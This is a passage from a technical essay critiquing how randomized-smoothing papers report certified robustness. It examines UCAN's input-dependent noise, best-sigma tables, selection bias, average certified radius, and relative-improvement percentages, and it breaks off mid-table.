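Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN needs no memory. In its strongest version, a small neural network called the generator takes the clean image x and produces the multipliers σ(x) and an offset μ(x), a fixed amount added to each value along with the noise. Certification then uses the same σ(x) and μ(x) for every perturbed copy of x, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the smoothed classifier is the same throughout the region and the ordinary proof applies.

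Their theorem is correct for the classifier it describes, which uses σ(x) and μ(x) on every input near x. Running this classifier requires knowing x, but in an attack the system receives only x + δ. Hong and colleagues' prediction procedure generates its noise settings from the input it receives, so it would use σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), a case the certificate doesn't cover.

They reply that smoothing always depends on the clean image, since the certified radius comes from votes collected there. The radius does depend on the clean image, but in ordinary smoothing the classifier does not. It adds noise at the same σ to a perturbed copy as to the clean image, so it can classify the copy without access to the original. UCAN's generator instead gives each test image its own classifier, and the reported certified accuracy combines results from thousands of them.

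In an extreme case, the generator could contain an ordinary, fragile image classifier. This classifier labels the clean image "panda", and the generator then produces an offset so strong that the base classifier predicts "panda" for practically every noisy copy. With the offset held constant, the vote is unanimous, and every correctly classified image receives the largest reportable radius. Certified accuracy then equals clean accuracy at every radius up to that limit. But an attacker can fool the fragile classifier with a tiny perturbation, which changes the offset and therefore the prediction.

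Hong and colleagues train the generator together with the classifier to make the classifier's predictions under noise more accurate, and they observe that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise. Some information about the class could pass through the offset as a result, though nothing indicates that they intended this.

The objection does not apply to UCAN's two simpler versions, which use either a fixed pattern or one set of multipliers and offsets learned for the whole dataset. Because every input gets the same noise, the proof holds for the deployed classifier. These versions improve the worst-direction radius only modestly, if at all. The large gains in Hong and colleagues' comparison with other methods come from the version that chooses noise for each image. A fair test of that version would search within the certified radius for perturbations that change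 the answer, running the generator on each perturbed image.

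## Choosing a different noise level for each column

Using a different noise level σ for each column of a table does not invalidate the certificates, although changing σ from image to image can, because each entry is still a valid result for one smoothed classifier with a constant σ. But the row then combines results from several classifiers, and often none of them achieves all the figures in it.

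### Low noise for small radii, high noise for large ones

The radius formula gives an image a certified radius of at least r only if the lower bound on its top-class probability is at least Φ(r/σ). The table lists this minimum for three noise levels.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
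| 0.75 | 99.87% | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

More noise lowers the share of votes needed to certify a given radius, but it also makes images harder to recognize, so fewer of them get a large share of votes for the right class. At radius 0, every noise level needs the same bare majority, and the lowest noise level does best. As the radius grows, the required share at low σ approaches 100%. At σ = 0.25 and radius 1.0, it is higher than 100,000 samples can establish.

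Sun and colleagues give CIFAR-10 results for plain Gaussian training, which adds noise to the training images. The first three rows below are their figures, in percent, for three separately trained models. The last row gives the highest figure in each column.

| Model | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
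| σ = 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| Best-σ row | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 |

The best-σ row looks like one classifier's results, but its 81.3% clean accuracy and its 23.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 come from different models. The first model certifies nothing at radius 1.0, and the second gets only 51.5% of clean images right.

In the last column, σ = 1.0 beats σ = 0.5 by only 0.1 points at radius 1.0, and its clean accuracy is 17.2 points lower. Another training seed could easily reverse the choice, but a reader who sees only the bottom row can't tell how close it was.

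Running all three models on each image and returning the answer with the largest radius would not produce the bottom row either. It would have the same problem as other methods that choose the noise level separately for each image.

### From one summary table to the next

In the summary table of their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues used the best σ for each radius. They printed that σ next to the radius, along with the certified accuracy and that classifier's clean accuracy, so readers can see that the table describes more than one classifier. Printing σ also made it possible to spot their mistaken entry at radius 2.0.

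In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) chose the whole training recipe for each column, not just the noise level. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier during training. For each training image, it searches for a perturbation that lowers the average probability of the right class over several noisy copies. It then adds noise to the perturbed image and trains the base classifier on the result.

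Raising ε, the largest perturbation allowed in training, is a second way to trade accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. In one series of their CIFAR-10 runs with σ fixed at 0.5, raising ε from 0.25 to 2.0 lowered clean accuracy from 64% to 47% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 10% to 23%. Their summary tables show the best model at each radius over all these settings but omit the noise levels, and the matching clean accuracies are in an appendix. On CIFAR-10, between the models used for the 0.25 and 2.25 columns, clean accuracy falls from 85% to 44% and CERTIFY's abstention rate rises from 1.7% to 13.2%.

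Carlini and colleagues restored the clean accuracy beside every entry. For each earlier method, they took the best result its paper reported at σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and used the same three levels for their own combination of a diffusion model and a classifier. These are their ImageNet results and the best earlier entry in each column, in percent, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Radius | Diffusion model and classifier | Best earlier method |
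|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1 (82.8) | 57.0 (68.0) |
| 1.0 | 54.3 (77.1) | 44.6 (57.0) |
| 1.5 | 38.1 (77.1) | 39.8 (49.8) |
| 2.0 | 29.5 (60.0) | 30.4 (49.8) |
| 3.0 | 13.1 (60.0) | 23.4 (49.8) |

In the paper's ImageNet table, the method leads only at radii 0.5 and 1.0, although the paper claims that it beats every earlier certified defense up to radius 2. The clean accuracies, shown in parentheses, are a better argument for the method. At radius 1.5, its certified accuracy is 1.7 points lower than the leader's but its clean accuracy is 27 points higher, a trade-off most users would probably accept.

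The clean accuracies also show that columns can differ in more than σ. One ensemble method in the table has a clean accuracy of 44.6% beside its entry at radius 2.0 and 38.6% beside its entry at 3.0. Both entries must come from σ = 1.0, the only one of the three noise levels that can reach radius 2.0, so the two columns show different models.

Even the clean accuracy can be ambiguous when two noise levels give nearly the same certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues list the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 22% at radius 1.0 and a clean accuracy of 66%. Salman and colleagues list the same 22% with a clean accuracy of 47%. One table probably uses the model with σ = 0.5 and the other the model with σ = 1.0, whose certified accuracies at that radius differ by one percentage point.

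### The argument for best-σ rows

Sun and colleagues want the field to stop ranking methods by average certified radius. They recommend comparing best-σ rows at a fixed sample count and failure probability. They assume a user who first decides which radius matters and then develops the best possible model for it. This user would never run σ = 1.0 to defend against perturbations of size 0.25, so a method's score at that radius with σ = 1.0 is irrelevant. Sun and colleagues add that research on deterministic certificates already works this way.

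I think choosing σ separately for each column is right when each column is read alone. It also avoids unfairly comparing two methods at a shared σ that happens to suit one of them. But a smoothing table with eight or ten columns looks like a curve, and authors often plot it as one. Papers on deterministic certificates typically report only one or two perturbation sizes, which few readers would join into a curve.

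The recommendation also hides much of a weakness that Sun and colleagues themselves point out. They show that newer training methods gain accuracy at large radii by giving up accuracy on hard images. At σ = 1.0, their own method, which is designed to do this, has a clean accuracy of 42.0%, against 51.5% for plain Gaussian training, and a certified accuracy of 39.4%, against 44.1%, at radius 0.25. In a best-σ row, the σ = 0.25 models fill those columns. The method then beats Gaussian training at every radius from 0.25 up and loses only at radius 0. This is fine for a user with one fixed radius, but a user who needs σ = 1.0 for protection against large perturbations must also use that model on clean and slightly perturbed images, where it is less accurate than the Gaussian-trained model.

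A deployed system usually has one σ, and an attacker chooses the size of the perturbation afterwards, so the system's operator needs the row for that σ.

### Many settings and one test set

The best score tends to rise as researchers try more settings, partly because they find better settings and partly by luck. Salman and colleagues' appendix tables list about 350 distinct settings for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet, compared with four and three for Cohen and colleagues.

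The search grids for their CIFAR-10 models with extra training data are of similar size. If they ran every combination, they tried 320 settings with pre-training and 240 with additional unlabeled images. For one comparison in the ℓ∞ norm, they took the best of all the CIFAR-10 models they had trained. In each case they chose the model by its score on the same test images they used for the reported results.

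How much luck does this let in? Suppose k settings have the same true accuracy, and each measured score is off by an independent random error with standard deviation s. The best score will then be too high by

$$\text{bias} = s \, m_k$$

on average, where $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. Errors that all settings share, such as an unusually easy set of test images, don't count toward s.

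For CIFAR-10, s is probably around 0.4 points. Training seeds contribute about 0.3 points, judging by Sun and colleagues' repeated runs. The choice of test images contributes about 0.2 points if any two settings differ on a tenth of the 10,000 images. With 500 ImageNet images, the same assumptions give an s of about 1 point.

| Settings tried (k) | $m_k$ | Bias on CIFAR-10 (points) | Bias on 500 ImageNet images (points) |
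|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 350 | 2.93 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

These are upper estimates for a given s, because settings that are truly worse seldom score highest by luck. In Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tables, only about a dozen settings come within two points of the best at radius 0.5, so the bias there is probably closer to 0.7 points than to 1.2. Luck could easily produce a one-point lead on 500 ImageNet images, but not their gains over Cohen and colleagues at that radius, which are 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

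The real improvement from searching is probably a bigger problem than the luck, because the baseline didn't get the same search. For plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' model scores 43% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, while Sun and colleagues report 50.0%. Sun and colleagues used four noisy copies of each training image, as newer methods do, and this may account for most of the difference. Against that stronger baseline, SmoothAdv's 15-point lead would shrink to 8 points.

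(Sun and colleagues' ablation table has a lower row for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5: 65.7, 54.9, 42.8, 32.5 and 22.0. This is close to what Cohen and colleagues got, so it may come from a network trained with a single noisy copy per image. Using it would change the 34.0 in the worked row to 32.5.)

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024, and all 13 customized the base model's training or design.

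Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting results on another would remove the luck that comes from the test images. This would be easy on ImageNet, where researchers typically certify 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 evaluation images and could choose σ on a different 500. Retraining with the chosen settings and a new seed would remove the remaining luck, which comes from training. Even after both steps, the row would still combine results from different classifiers.

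### Which noise levels are allowed

A best-σ row also depends on the list of noise levels to choose from. Salman and colleagues include σ = 0.12, which is useful only at the smallest radii. With that level available, SmoothAdv with extra training data reaches 81% at radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues leave out σ = 0.12, and their table lists the same method at 74.9%. They print their own best figure in that column, 79.3%, in bold as the highest.

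They applied the same restriction to their own method, so the comparison is fair in that sense, and their method might well have done better with less noise too. But the published figures don't show which method is better at radius 0.25.

The restriction probably matters more for methods that, unlike most smoothing methods, can change σ without training a new network. Carlini and colleagues point out that their diffusion model can do this, so they could have tried many values of σ in each column. A finer search could have raised the accuracies in their best-σ row but not lowered them.

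### Separate rows, or one noise level per method

The simplest alternative is to print one row for each σ, as Sun and colleagues do in their main table. A reader can work out the best-σ row from these, but not the reverse. Separate rows also make errors visible. For example, Salman and colleagues' summary lists the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers as 7% at radius 2.0 and 4% at 2.25, but their detailed tables give 10% and 8% for the σ = 1.0 model. With the detailed figures, SmoothAdv's lead at 2.25 falls from 12 percentage points to 8.

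A row labeled with one σ may still combine several models. Salman and colleagues plot results in three ways: the best model at each radius across all settings, the best model at each radius for each σ, and one representative model for each σ. Only in the third plot does each curve come from a single classifier.

Zhang and Frank instead choose a single σ for each method and use it in every column. In their experiment on rotated digits, they pick the σ with the largest area under the certified accuracy curve, computed as the sum of the certified accuracies at five radii. This gives σ = 0.75 for their main method and 0.06 for the earlier method, α-smoothing. Using the same σ for both would have been unfair, because α-smoothing certifies nothing on this task at σ = 0.5 or above. Their figures of 95%, 95%, 95%, 54% and 5% at radii from 0.05 to 0.25 therefore all come from one model.

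They chose σ on the same 100 test images they used for their reported results, so some selection bias remains. This bias is probably small compared with their 56-point lead at radius 0.15. In two other experiments, they chose from twice as many settings for the baseline, α-smoothing, as for their own method, so any selection bias should have favored the baseline.

The result also depends on which radii go into the sum. For the Gaussian models in the worked table, adding up the five columns gives 230.4 for σ = 0.25, 229.7 for σ = 0.5 and 185.3 for σ = 1.0. Adding a column for radius 1.25, where the models score 0, 15.9 and 18.2, makes σ = 0.5 the winner by 15 points. Authors who select σ this way should fix the radii before they see the results. (Using the area under the complete curve avoids the choice of columns, but that area is the average certified radius.)

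### Extra data and larger networks

Two rows in the same table can also come from models trained on different data. Salman and colleagues report results for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 with and without extra training data. The extra data consisted of small ImageNet images used for pre-training, 500,000 unlabeled images that another network had labeled, or both. The table shows their best-σ results, in percent.

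| Training data | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With pre-training | 80 | 62 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With unlabeled images | 80 | 63 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

Extra data adds as much as 8 points at radius 0.25 but almost nothing at radius 1.5 and above. A method that uses extra data will therefore look especially strong in the left-hand columns, whatever its other merits.

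Carlini and colleagues' table has a column that marks the use of extra data, and on ImageNet theirs is the only method marked. It combines a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million that labels 88.6% of ordinary images correctly. Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which is far smaller. Carlini and colleagues present the use of ready-made models as the point of their method, and it is a practical advantage. But their lead of 14 points at radius 0.5 reflects the larger networks and extra data as well as the denoising.

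Their CIFAR-10 table allows a closer comparison because it includes SmoothAdv with extra data. At radius 0.5, their fine-tuned model scores 65.5%, which is 5.1 points above the best method trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 2.1 points above SmoothAdv with extra data.

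## Average certified radius and the proposed replacement

Besides the certified accuracy curve, many authors report a single number by which to rank methods. The usual choice is the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set. An image counts as zero if the prediction is wrong or the procedure abstains:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right]$$

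In the invented five-image test set, the three correctly classified images have radii of 1.15, 0.63 and 0.33. Their sum divided by five gives an ACR of 0.42, which is also the area under the certified accuracy curve.

### One number for crossing curves

ACR came into use with Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*. They pointed out that two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius, and the curves of competing methods often cross. Their method, also called MACER, is meant to enlarge the certified radius directly during training. Votes can't guide training, because a tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves every vote unchanged. MACER therefore replaces each vote with the network's class probabilities.

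These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 50 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 23 | 0.709 |
| MACER | 66 | 53 | 38 | 19 | 12 | 0.726 |

MACER has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv, but certifies about half as many images at radius 1.75. MACER is the better choice for a user worried about small perturbations, and SmoothAdv for one worried about large ones. Readers can't see this difference from the ACRs, which are almost equal. Zhai and colleagues print both curves and acknowledge that SmoothAdv does better at some radii, but conclude that their method is more effective.

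Of the 13 papers that Sun and colleagues surveyed, ten claimed the state of the art, and eight of those ten reported average certified radius (ACR). In seven of those eight, certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

### What raises the average

Sun and colleagues want researchers to abandon ACR. They begin with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Its votes are always unanimous, so every image of that class gets the largest reportable radius, which grows without limit as the sample count n rises. If the dataset has K classes and the classifier returns the most common one, then

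$$\text{ACR} \ge \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

With enough samples, this useless classifier can reach any ACR, but the number needed can be very large. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 it scores 0.38 with 100,000 samples per image, and it would need about 150 million to match the 0.534 of ordinary Gaussian training. Raising σ increases its ACR without extra samples, since noise doesn't affect a constant answer. At σ = 2.5 and the usual 100,000 samples, the same classifier would score 0.95, more than any CIFAR-10 model in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Papers normally compare ACR at a shared σ, which prevents this, but the example shows that ACRs from different noise levels shouldn't be ranked together.

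The second argument is that average certified radius gives the most weight to improvements on images the classifier already handles confidently. At σ = 1, raising an image's top-class probability $p_A$ from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.03 to its radius, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 0.27. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, and an image on which the classifier always fails would have to reach a $p_A$ of 0.76 to add as much as that increase. An image with $p_A$ below 0.5 adds nothing, so a method that lifts a hundred images from 0.1 to 0.49 does not increase the average.

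The extra radius on an easy image is real protection, but ACR counts it the same as protection for an image that had none, even if no plausible attack is that large. ACR gives no credit to images below 0.5, but neither does certified accuracy, which counts them as failures at every radius.

Sun and colleagues combine the two arguments in a toy example. A dataset has two equally common classes, σ is 1, and α is 0.001. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half of the images, with a $p_A$ of 1. The other is right on every image, with a $p_A$ of 0.9.

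| Samples per image | ACR, always the same class | ACR, right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of samples n grows. The first classifier, the useless one, leads when n is small because the second classifier's lower bound is then far below 0.9. That bound rises quickly with n, and the second classifier takes the lead. But its radius cannot exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, about 1.28, while the first classifier's radius keeps rising. With 100,000 samples, the useless classifier is ahead again, with an average radius of about 1.9 against 1.3.

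Rankings by certified accuracy at a single radius can also reverse when the number of samples, n, changes. At radius 0.8, the second classifier certifies no images with 100 samples and all of them with 200, while the first certifies half in both cases. So the reversals are mainly a reason to hold n fixed. The result at 100,000 samples is a stronger objection to ACR, because a classifier that ignores its input scores higher than one that is always right.

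### Training that gives up on hard images

To test whether neglecting hard images raises ACR in practice, Sun and colleagues built a training method that neglects them. They made three changes to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10.

1. Partway through training, at epoch 60 or 70 of 150, they discarded every training image whose $p_A$ was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
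2. Every ten epochs they estimated the certified radius of each remaining image, and showed images with a large radius to the network more often.
3. For images the network already classified well under noise, they searched for noise of the same overall size that would still fool it, and trained on that.

The resulting ACRs are the highest in their CIFAR-10 comparison.

| Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
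|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS (best earlier method) | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |
| Easy-image training | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. When they repeated the training with three seeds, the mean ACRs were 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so the lead at 0.25 disappears and the one at 0.5 shrinks to 0.002. Differences this small mean little, because even the same method's ACR varies more between papers. MACER's ACR at σ = 0.5 is 0.726 in its own paper and 0.680 in Sun and colleagues' table, a larger gap than separates many rival methods.

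The ImageNet experiments left out the second change. In these experiments, easy-image training achieved 94.6%, 96.5% and 85.2% of the best earlier method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

The experiment shows that a record ACR is not evidence of robustness across the whole dataset, since a method can reach one after discarding 42% of its training images. It doesn't show whether earlier methods made their gains the same way, so Sun and colleagues used the average gradient size to measure how strongly easy images ($p_A$ above 0.5) and hard ones influence the weights of a trained network. The ratio of easy to hard is 0.45 for Gaussian training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, so CAT-RS seems to concentrate on easy images. Among the three methods in between, the ratio doesn't always rise with ACR. Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv (0.716 against 0.684) but a lower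 ratio (0.78 against 1.00).

Focusing on easy images also does not always reduce accuracy on hard ones. In Sun and colleagues' ablation, the second change alone raised certified accuracy above that of Gaussian training at every listed radius from 0.25 up, at all three noise levels. It lowered accuracy at radius 0 by at most 1.6 percentage points. At σ = 0.5, for example, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 31.7%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 68.1%. In this case, the ACR gain of 0.10 reflects a classifier that most users would prefer.

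### What remains of earlier progress

Newer training methods have made smoothed classifiers much more robust at large radii, and Sun and colleagues say that the field has made progress. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1.0, in percent.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.534 |
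| MACER | 39.5 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 0.760 |
| SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 0.790 |
| CAT-RS | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 0.815 |
| Easy-image training | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 0.844 |

All four newer methods certify at least three times as many images as Gaussian training at radius 2.0. Their accuracy is 8 to 12 points lower than Gaussian training's at radius 0 and about the same at radius 0.5. ACR combines the gain and the loss into a single number, which improves by 42% to 58%.

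The average also includes radii that the table leaves out. The area under the curves up to radius 2.5 accounts for only about 0.01 of easy-image training's 0.03 lead over CAT-RS. The rest comes from larger radii, where at most one image in six still has a certificate.

Sun and colleagues go too far when they write that all current training methods reduce accuracy on hard inputs. In their own ImageNet table, CAT-RS at σ = 1.0 equals Gaussian training at radius 0, with 43.6%, and beats it at every other listed radius. Zhai and colleagues report that MACER beats the Gaussian-trained ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues at radius 0 at all three noise levels, by 1 to 7 points. (MACER had more training, with two noisy copies per image instead of one and 120 epochs instead of 90, which may explain part of this.)

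### The distribution of the top-class probability

Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of $p_A$ over the test set alongside best-σ rows, for readers who may need results at another n or α. The distribution would be estimated with a large sample, such as n = 100,000. The published curve would show, for every p between 0.5 and 1, the share of test images for which the base classifier correctly labels at least a fraction p of noisy copies.

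For one model at one noise level, this curve holds nearly the same information as a full certified accuracy curve, with a different horizontal axis. A certified accuracy of 25.6% at radius 1.5 with σ = 1.0 means that 25.6% of the images have a $p_A$ of about 0.936 or more, because CERTIFY requires that value with 100,000 samples. A reader can therefore convert published curves into distributions of $p_A$ point by point. The advantage of the new axis is that it doesn't depend on α and hardly depends on n once n is large.

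If two models have the same σ, the one whose curve is higher at every p from 0.5 to 1 has the higher expected certified accuracy at every radius, n and α. It also has the higher ACR. This is because an image with a higher $p_A$ is always at least as likely to be certified. (Images with $p_A$ below 0.5 can be certified only through sampling error, with probability at most α.) The comparison may not hold for models with different noise levels, because the same $p_A$ then gives different radii.

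Few methods pass this test. Sun and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, and in seven of the 63 resulting pairs they identified one method as better at every radius. For example, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, another training method, at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. One of the seven results is doubtful because easy-image training leads CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 by only 0.1 points at radius 0.75, and a different random seed could reverse that lead.

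No method beats plain Gaussian training at every threshold, because Gaussian training has the most images above each threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65. By this standard alone, six years of research on CIFAR-10 would count as no improvement. That is too harsh on methods that triple certified accuracy at radius 2.0, so the test is better for identifying clear improvements than as a requirement for publication.

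### Recomputing results from vote counts

The distribution comes from counting how many of each test image's n noisy copies the base classifier assigned to the correct class. A reader who has these counts can compute certified accuracy at other settings without running the network.

To evaluate a new radius r, the reader checks whether each existing bound meets the requirement, Φ(r/σ). To use a new α, the reader first recomputes each bound from the same votes.

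A smaller sample count n′ takes one more step. The reader finds k, the smallest number of votes out of n′ whose lower bound meets the requirement. An image whose share of correct votes was $\hat{p}_i$ in the large sample will get at least k votes in the small one with a probability given by the binomial distribution. The average of these probabilities is the expected certified accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\left(\text{Binomial}(n', \hat{p}_i) \ge k\right)$$

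The five-image test set, certified at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, can serve as an example.

- **New radius.** Radius 0.75 requires a bound of 0.933. Only image 1, with 0.989, reaches it, so certified accuracy is 20%.
- **New α.** At α = 0.05 the bound for image 5, on which CERTIFY abstained, rises to 0.5004. If those votes were for the correct class, certified accuracy at radius 0 rises from 60% to 80%, although the new certificate covers a radius of only 0.0005.
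- **Smaller n.** With 100 samples and α = 0.001, an image needs 95 votes to be certified at radius 0.5. Image 1, with 99% of the votes, almost always gets them. Image 3, with 90%, gets them about 6% of the time. Expected certified accuracy falls from 40% to 21%.

Sun and colleagues do this for their own model at σ = 1.0, supposing it is certified on a small device with 100 samples and α = 0.01. Certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires 81 of the 100 votes. They look up the share of images with a $p_A$ of at least 0.81 and get 31.6%, compared with 36.5% at the standard settings. Cutting computation a thousandfold would therefore lower certified accuracy at this radius by about five percentage points.

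Their lookup is a shortcut that treats 0.81 as a sharp cut-off. An image with a $p_A$ of 0.78 would get at least 81 votes more than a quarter of the time, and one with 0.85 would fall short about one time in ten. These errors partly cancel, and a reader who has the individual counts can avoid them by using the formula.

Recomputing works well only for smaller samples. If an image received all 100,000 votes, its $p_A$ could be 0.99995 or 0.9999999, so a reader can't determine from the counts what radius a sample of ten million would certify. Votes at one noise level also don't determine the votes at another, so each σ needs its own file.

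### Which metrics papers have used since

Researchers still use ACR. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to handle errors from the diffusion model that denoises its input. They claim state-of-the-art results in both certified accuracy and ACR.

Their ACRs don't match their certified accuracy curves. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they report an ACR of 1.122, but the certified accuracies in the same row allow an area under the curve of at most 0.90. The printed formula divides by the size of the whole test set, but the numbers fit an average over only the correctly classified images. Multiplying 1.122 by the 75.2% of images classified correctly gives 0.84, which agrees with the curve.

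This difference in definition matters when comparing the numbers with another paper's. Hedayatnia and colleagues list an ACR of 0.991 for an existing method at σ = 1.0 that classifies only 38.6% of images correctly. The usual definition gives about 0.38, which is worse than plain Gaussian training, whereas the listed figure is higher than the 0.844 of easy-image training. Their own method still beats their main baseline on CIFAR-10 after the correction.

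Their MNIST table has another problem, because it takes the results of older methods from the original papers. At σ = 0.25 it lists 0.933 for SmoothMix and 0.788 for one version of their own method. They used 10,000 samples, which limits any classifier's score to 0.80.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also keeps ACR, but calculates it from the distribution of $p_A$. It multiplies the radius at each value of $p_A$ by the share of images with that value and adds up the results. This makes it possible to estimate how much the average falls when n is smaller. According to the paper, the distribution depends on the model and dataset and doesn't seem to follow any standard form.

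Three of the critics have since published their own method, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image and a second to classify it. The main tables report only certified accuracy at each radius, without ACR or the distribution of $p_A$. That distribution would not be enough to recompute the certified radius, which is the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise level and one for the class. Recomputing it would take two vote counts and a noise level for every image.

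The table shows at which radii their method is better or worse, which an average could not. On ImageNet, it beats the best earlier method of its kind by 7 points at radius 1.0 (48.0% against 41.0%) but is 8 points worse at radius 2.0 (17.0% against 25.2%).

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) also report certified accuracy at chosen radii. The first uses only 200 samples per input. The second, which recertifies a released CIFAR-10 model, also reports the share of inputs with a certified radius above zero. No published reply defending ACR seems to exist.

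## Improvement over the best baseline

Many authors sum up their results by how far a new method beats earlier ones. Some subtract the scores and give the gain in percentage points. Others divide the gain by the earlier score. At each radius r, they take the highest certified accuracy among all earlier methods in the table and compute

$$\text{relative improvement}(r) = \frac{A_{\text{new}}(r) - A_{\text{best}}(r)}{A_{\text{best}}(r)}$$

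A rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of ten points and a relative improvement of 20%.

### Why the percentage grows with the radius

Certified accuracy falls toward zero as the radius grows, so the same gain in percentage points becomes a larger relative improvement. For example, a gain of three points is a relative improvement of 5% over a baseline of 60%, but 100% over a baseline of 3%.

At larger radii, the percentage improvement can be higher even though the gain in points is smaller. Suppose the baseline is Sun and colleagues' Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 model at σ = 1.0, and a new method enlarges every certified radius by a quarter. At radius 1.25, certified accuracy would rise from 18.2% to 23.8%, a gain of 5.6 points, or 31%. At radius 2.5, it would rise from 2.3% to 6.0%, a gain of 3.7 points, or 161%.

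Dividing the gain by the share of images that the baseline fails to certify would instead favor small radii, where certified accuracy is higher. An increase from 60% to 63% removes 7.5% of the failures, while an increase from 3% to 6% removes 3.1%.

Rounding error also has a larger effect on relative improvement when the baseline's score is low. If a paper reports 4% for the baseline and 8% for the new method, the relative improvement is 100%, but calculated from the unrounded scores it could be anywhere from 67% to 143%.

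### When the baseline is zero or missing

If every earlier method scores zero, the relative improvement is undefined. If the strongest earlier method has no entry at some radius, the next strongest becomes the baseline and the relative improvement increases sharply.

Both happen in a CIFAR-10 table by Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, which presents the forerunner of UCAN. At radius 2.25 their method certifies 32% of images and the best of three baselines 9%. That baseline's row ends there. At 2.5 the only remaining one has 3%, against 28% for the new method. The lead grows from 23 to 25 points, but the relative improvement would go from 256% to 833%. At 3.0 it would be 1,800%, and at 3.25, where the last baseline has zero, no percentage exists. (Hong and Hong don't report gains in this form.)

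### UCAN's 182.6%

In the abstract of their UCAN paper, Hong and colleagues report that certified accuracy improves by up to 182.6%. This figure comes from their CIFAR-10 table, at radius 2.25. The table below gives their results by worst-direction radius, with certified accuracy in percent. I calculated the gains in points and derived the baselines from the printed percentages.

| Radius | UCAN | Baseline behind the percentage | Gain in points | Relative improvement |
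|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 83 | 81 | 2 | 2.5% |
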